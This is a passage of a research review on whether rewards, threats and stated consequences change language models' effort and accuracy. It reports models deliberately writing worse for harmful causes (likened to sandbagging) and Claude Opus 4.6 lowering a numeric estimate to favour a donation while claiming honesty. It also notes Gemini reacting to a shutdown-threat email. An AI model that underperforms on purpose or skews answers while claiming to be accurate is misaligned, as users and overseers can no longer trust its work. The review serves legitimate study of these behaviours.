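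Tips and threats did not generally help, and offering a trillion dollars had no notably different effect from offering a thousand. Scores differed from those for the plain question by a statistically significant amount in 5 of the 40 combinations of prompt and model on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, and some of these differences were losses. One prompt contained an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

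The largest gain was about 10 points, for one model on the engineering questions. The prompt cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and would receive $1 billion for doing a good job. It also told the model to complete the task fully and said that the model's predecessor had died for not checking its own work. We can't attribute the gain to the billion dollars, because the prompt also contained a role and something close to an exhortation.

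Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, by up to 36 points in either direction. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt can greatly change accuracy on a question, but that nobody can predict which questions will be affected. Some of these changes are probably chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores in two sets of 25 attempts will differ with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A difference of 36 points or more would occur in about one comparison in 100, and the experiment allowed thousands of comparisons. Scores on many questions would vary less, because the model gets them nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Retesting the questions with the largest changes would show which changes were real.

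Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), economists and computer scientists at the University of Bergamo, tested a larger range of models in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. In one prompt they promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, in another they told the model there would be no payment, and in a neutral prompt they did not mention money. Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the bonus, 68.1 per cent with no payment and 68.5 per cent with the neutral prompt. Telling the model that it was a human participant made no difference either.

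Each average comes from 3,680 answers, so the study could have missed a gain of one or two points, but probably not a gain of five. Some tasks were too easy or too hard to show a gain. Every model got every sum right with the neutral prompt, and eight models solved none of the Sudokus. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and any that exceeded the limit counted as wrong. This may have hidden an effect, because a bonus that led a model to reason for longer could have lowered its score.

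Belotti and colleagues attribute their result to language models having "no effort margin to adjust". They argue that each query sets off a fixed computational process, so a model always makes the maximum effort its design allows. This applies the fixed-compute argument to a whole answer, where it doesn't hold. Their claim also conflicts with the exhortation result. If models always did their best, telling them to do so couldn't have improved their essays.

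A better explanation for the lack of effect on tests with right answers is that the models may have had little unused ability. Before choosing their writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman tried the strongest exhortation they could think of on GPQA, the mathematics competition AIME and LiveCodeBench. According to Ackerman, scores didn't improve on any of them. If even a direct instruction to make an effort doesn't help on GPQA, the failure of a tip there is little evidence about whether models respond to rewards. The writing tasks are a fairer test, because the first condition held in nearly every combination of model and task.

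### Rewards and the length of reasoning

These experiments mostly measured the quality of answers, but a reward could change how much a model reasons without changing how well it does. Zhou and Ackerman compared the essays that models wrote with reasoning on, and didn't compare the length of their reasoning traces. Belotti and colleagues counted tokens but reported the counts only for the neutral prompt. Nahum and colleagues measured only the length of replies, in older models that didn't write separate reasoning traces.

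So the evidence that incentives don't improve a model's work is stronger than the evidence that they don't make it reason more. A model might reason longer about an essay that could save 1,000 lives and then write one that the judges liked no better. Zhou and Ackerman's design would suit a test of this, because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the outcome. An experimenter could run the pairs with reasoning on and compare the number of tokens in the traces.

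### Worse work for harmful causes

The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did respond to one kind of outcome. When winning would fund something harmful, such as research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, the models' texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts from a contest with no sponsor. The effect was clearest for grant abstracts and fairly small for translations. For essays and incident reports, the average win rates were below 50 per cent, but the intervals included 50 per cent.

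This could be a sign of goals. A person who has to take part in a fundraiser for a cause they object to might make a half-hearted attempt, and Zhou and Ackerman say the result looks like sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It could also be a weaker form of refusal. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and some prompts led to outright refusals, which they removed before the comparison. In some of the remaining texts, the same trained reaction may have been too weak to stop the model but strong enough to make it write less.

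On the refusal explanation, words about weapons make a short and guarded text more likely, whatever would happen if the model won. We could separate the two by reversing the consequence:

- "If your essay wins, the sponsor will fund the weapons research."
- "If your essay wins, the sponsor will cancel the weapons research."

A model with the goal of preventing harm should write worse when worse writing would prevent harm, and better when better writing would. A model that has only learned to avoid the subject should write worse in both cases. Zhou and Ackerman didn't include a reversal like this.

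For now, trained refusal seems the more likely explanation. A model that held back to prevent deaths should also have made some extra effort to save 1,000 people, and the models didn't. The weaker work for low-ranked policies is some evidence against this explanation, because a model can rank a policy low without refusing to discuss it. But that pattern comes from a small part of the data, and the lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. Developers may also have trained the models to be cautious about those subjects.

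### What a defender of incentives can reply

A defender can say that the models didn't believe in the stakes. It is odd for a sponsor to save 60 giraffes because a model won an essay contest, and a promise the model thinks is unlikely to be true should have little effect, as with the pupil who doubts she will keep her dollars. Ackerman answers that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. He adds that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning traces and much more often took the scenario at face value.

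His first answer depends on why the harmful causes had an effect. If the models were reacting to the subject of weapons, they need not have believed what they were told about the sponsor. His second answer is better evidence, though a trace doesn't always reflect what led to a model's output. The prompts also included instructions to leave the contest out of the texts and focus solely on the topic, which may have made the stakes seem irrelevant.

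The reply that the models were already working near their limit is weaker, at least for writing. The exhortation had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, so there was room for better work. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for high-ranked outcomes with texts from the ordinary prompt, the texts for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time, so the outcomes didn't improve the writing.

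A more promising reply starts from a suggestion by Slama and colleagues that training models to be helpful may drown out their other preferences. Suppose a unit of good work is worth $100 to a model because it helps the user, and a preferred outcome adds $1. In the economists' model, effort then rises from 200 units to 202, a difference no judge would notice. The exhortation could still have a large effect, because the model can infer from it that the user wants a longer and more ambitious essay than it would have guessed. On this account, the model does allocate its work toward the goal of satisfying the user.

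The experiments can't rule out this explanation. But it defends goal-directed allocation by conceding that most incentives do little, since a tip would be nearly useless compared with a clear description of the work. It also makes a testable prediction. If exhortations work by telling the model what the task requires, a plain request for a longer essay with deeper arguments should do about as well as an appeal to care and effort.

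The defender can also point out that Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that some of those models do change their answers when a consequence is attached. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above a certain threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swapped the two causes.

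Most of the models gave different estimates in the two versions, and the difference favoured the good cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate of 40 million or less. According to a summary of its reasoning, it first calculated 54 million, then revised it to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was giving an honest answer.

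This design includes the reversal that the harmful-cause comparison lacks. Both versions mention a good and a bad cause, so the words alone can't explain why the estimates moved in opposite directions. The models must have responded to which answer would lead to which donation. That is fairly strong evidence that a stated outcome can influence what these models do, as the third and fourth conditions require.

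But the outcome influenced which number they gave, not how well they did the work. In the giraffe test, a model can secure the donation just by naming a suitable number, whereas in the essay contest it has to write a better essay and hope to win. Donation advice and accuracy differ in the same way in Slama and colleagues' study. In both comparisons, preferences had a clear effect where the answer itself could settle the outcome, and little or none where the model would have had to do better work.

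Betley and colleagues report one exploratory experiment that comes closer to testing effort. Models working as agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A defender of incentives needs this kind of result, because the models' persistence depended on who would benefit. However, a model could be persisting more for a recipient it likes or giving up sooner on one it dislikes. If giving up sooner explains the difference, the result resembles the weaker work for harmful causes. Adding a recipient to whom the model is indifferent would help distinguish between these explanations.
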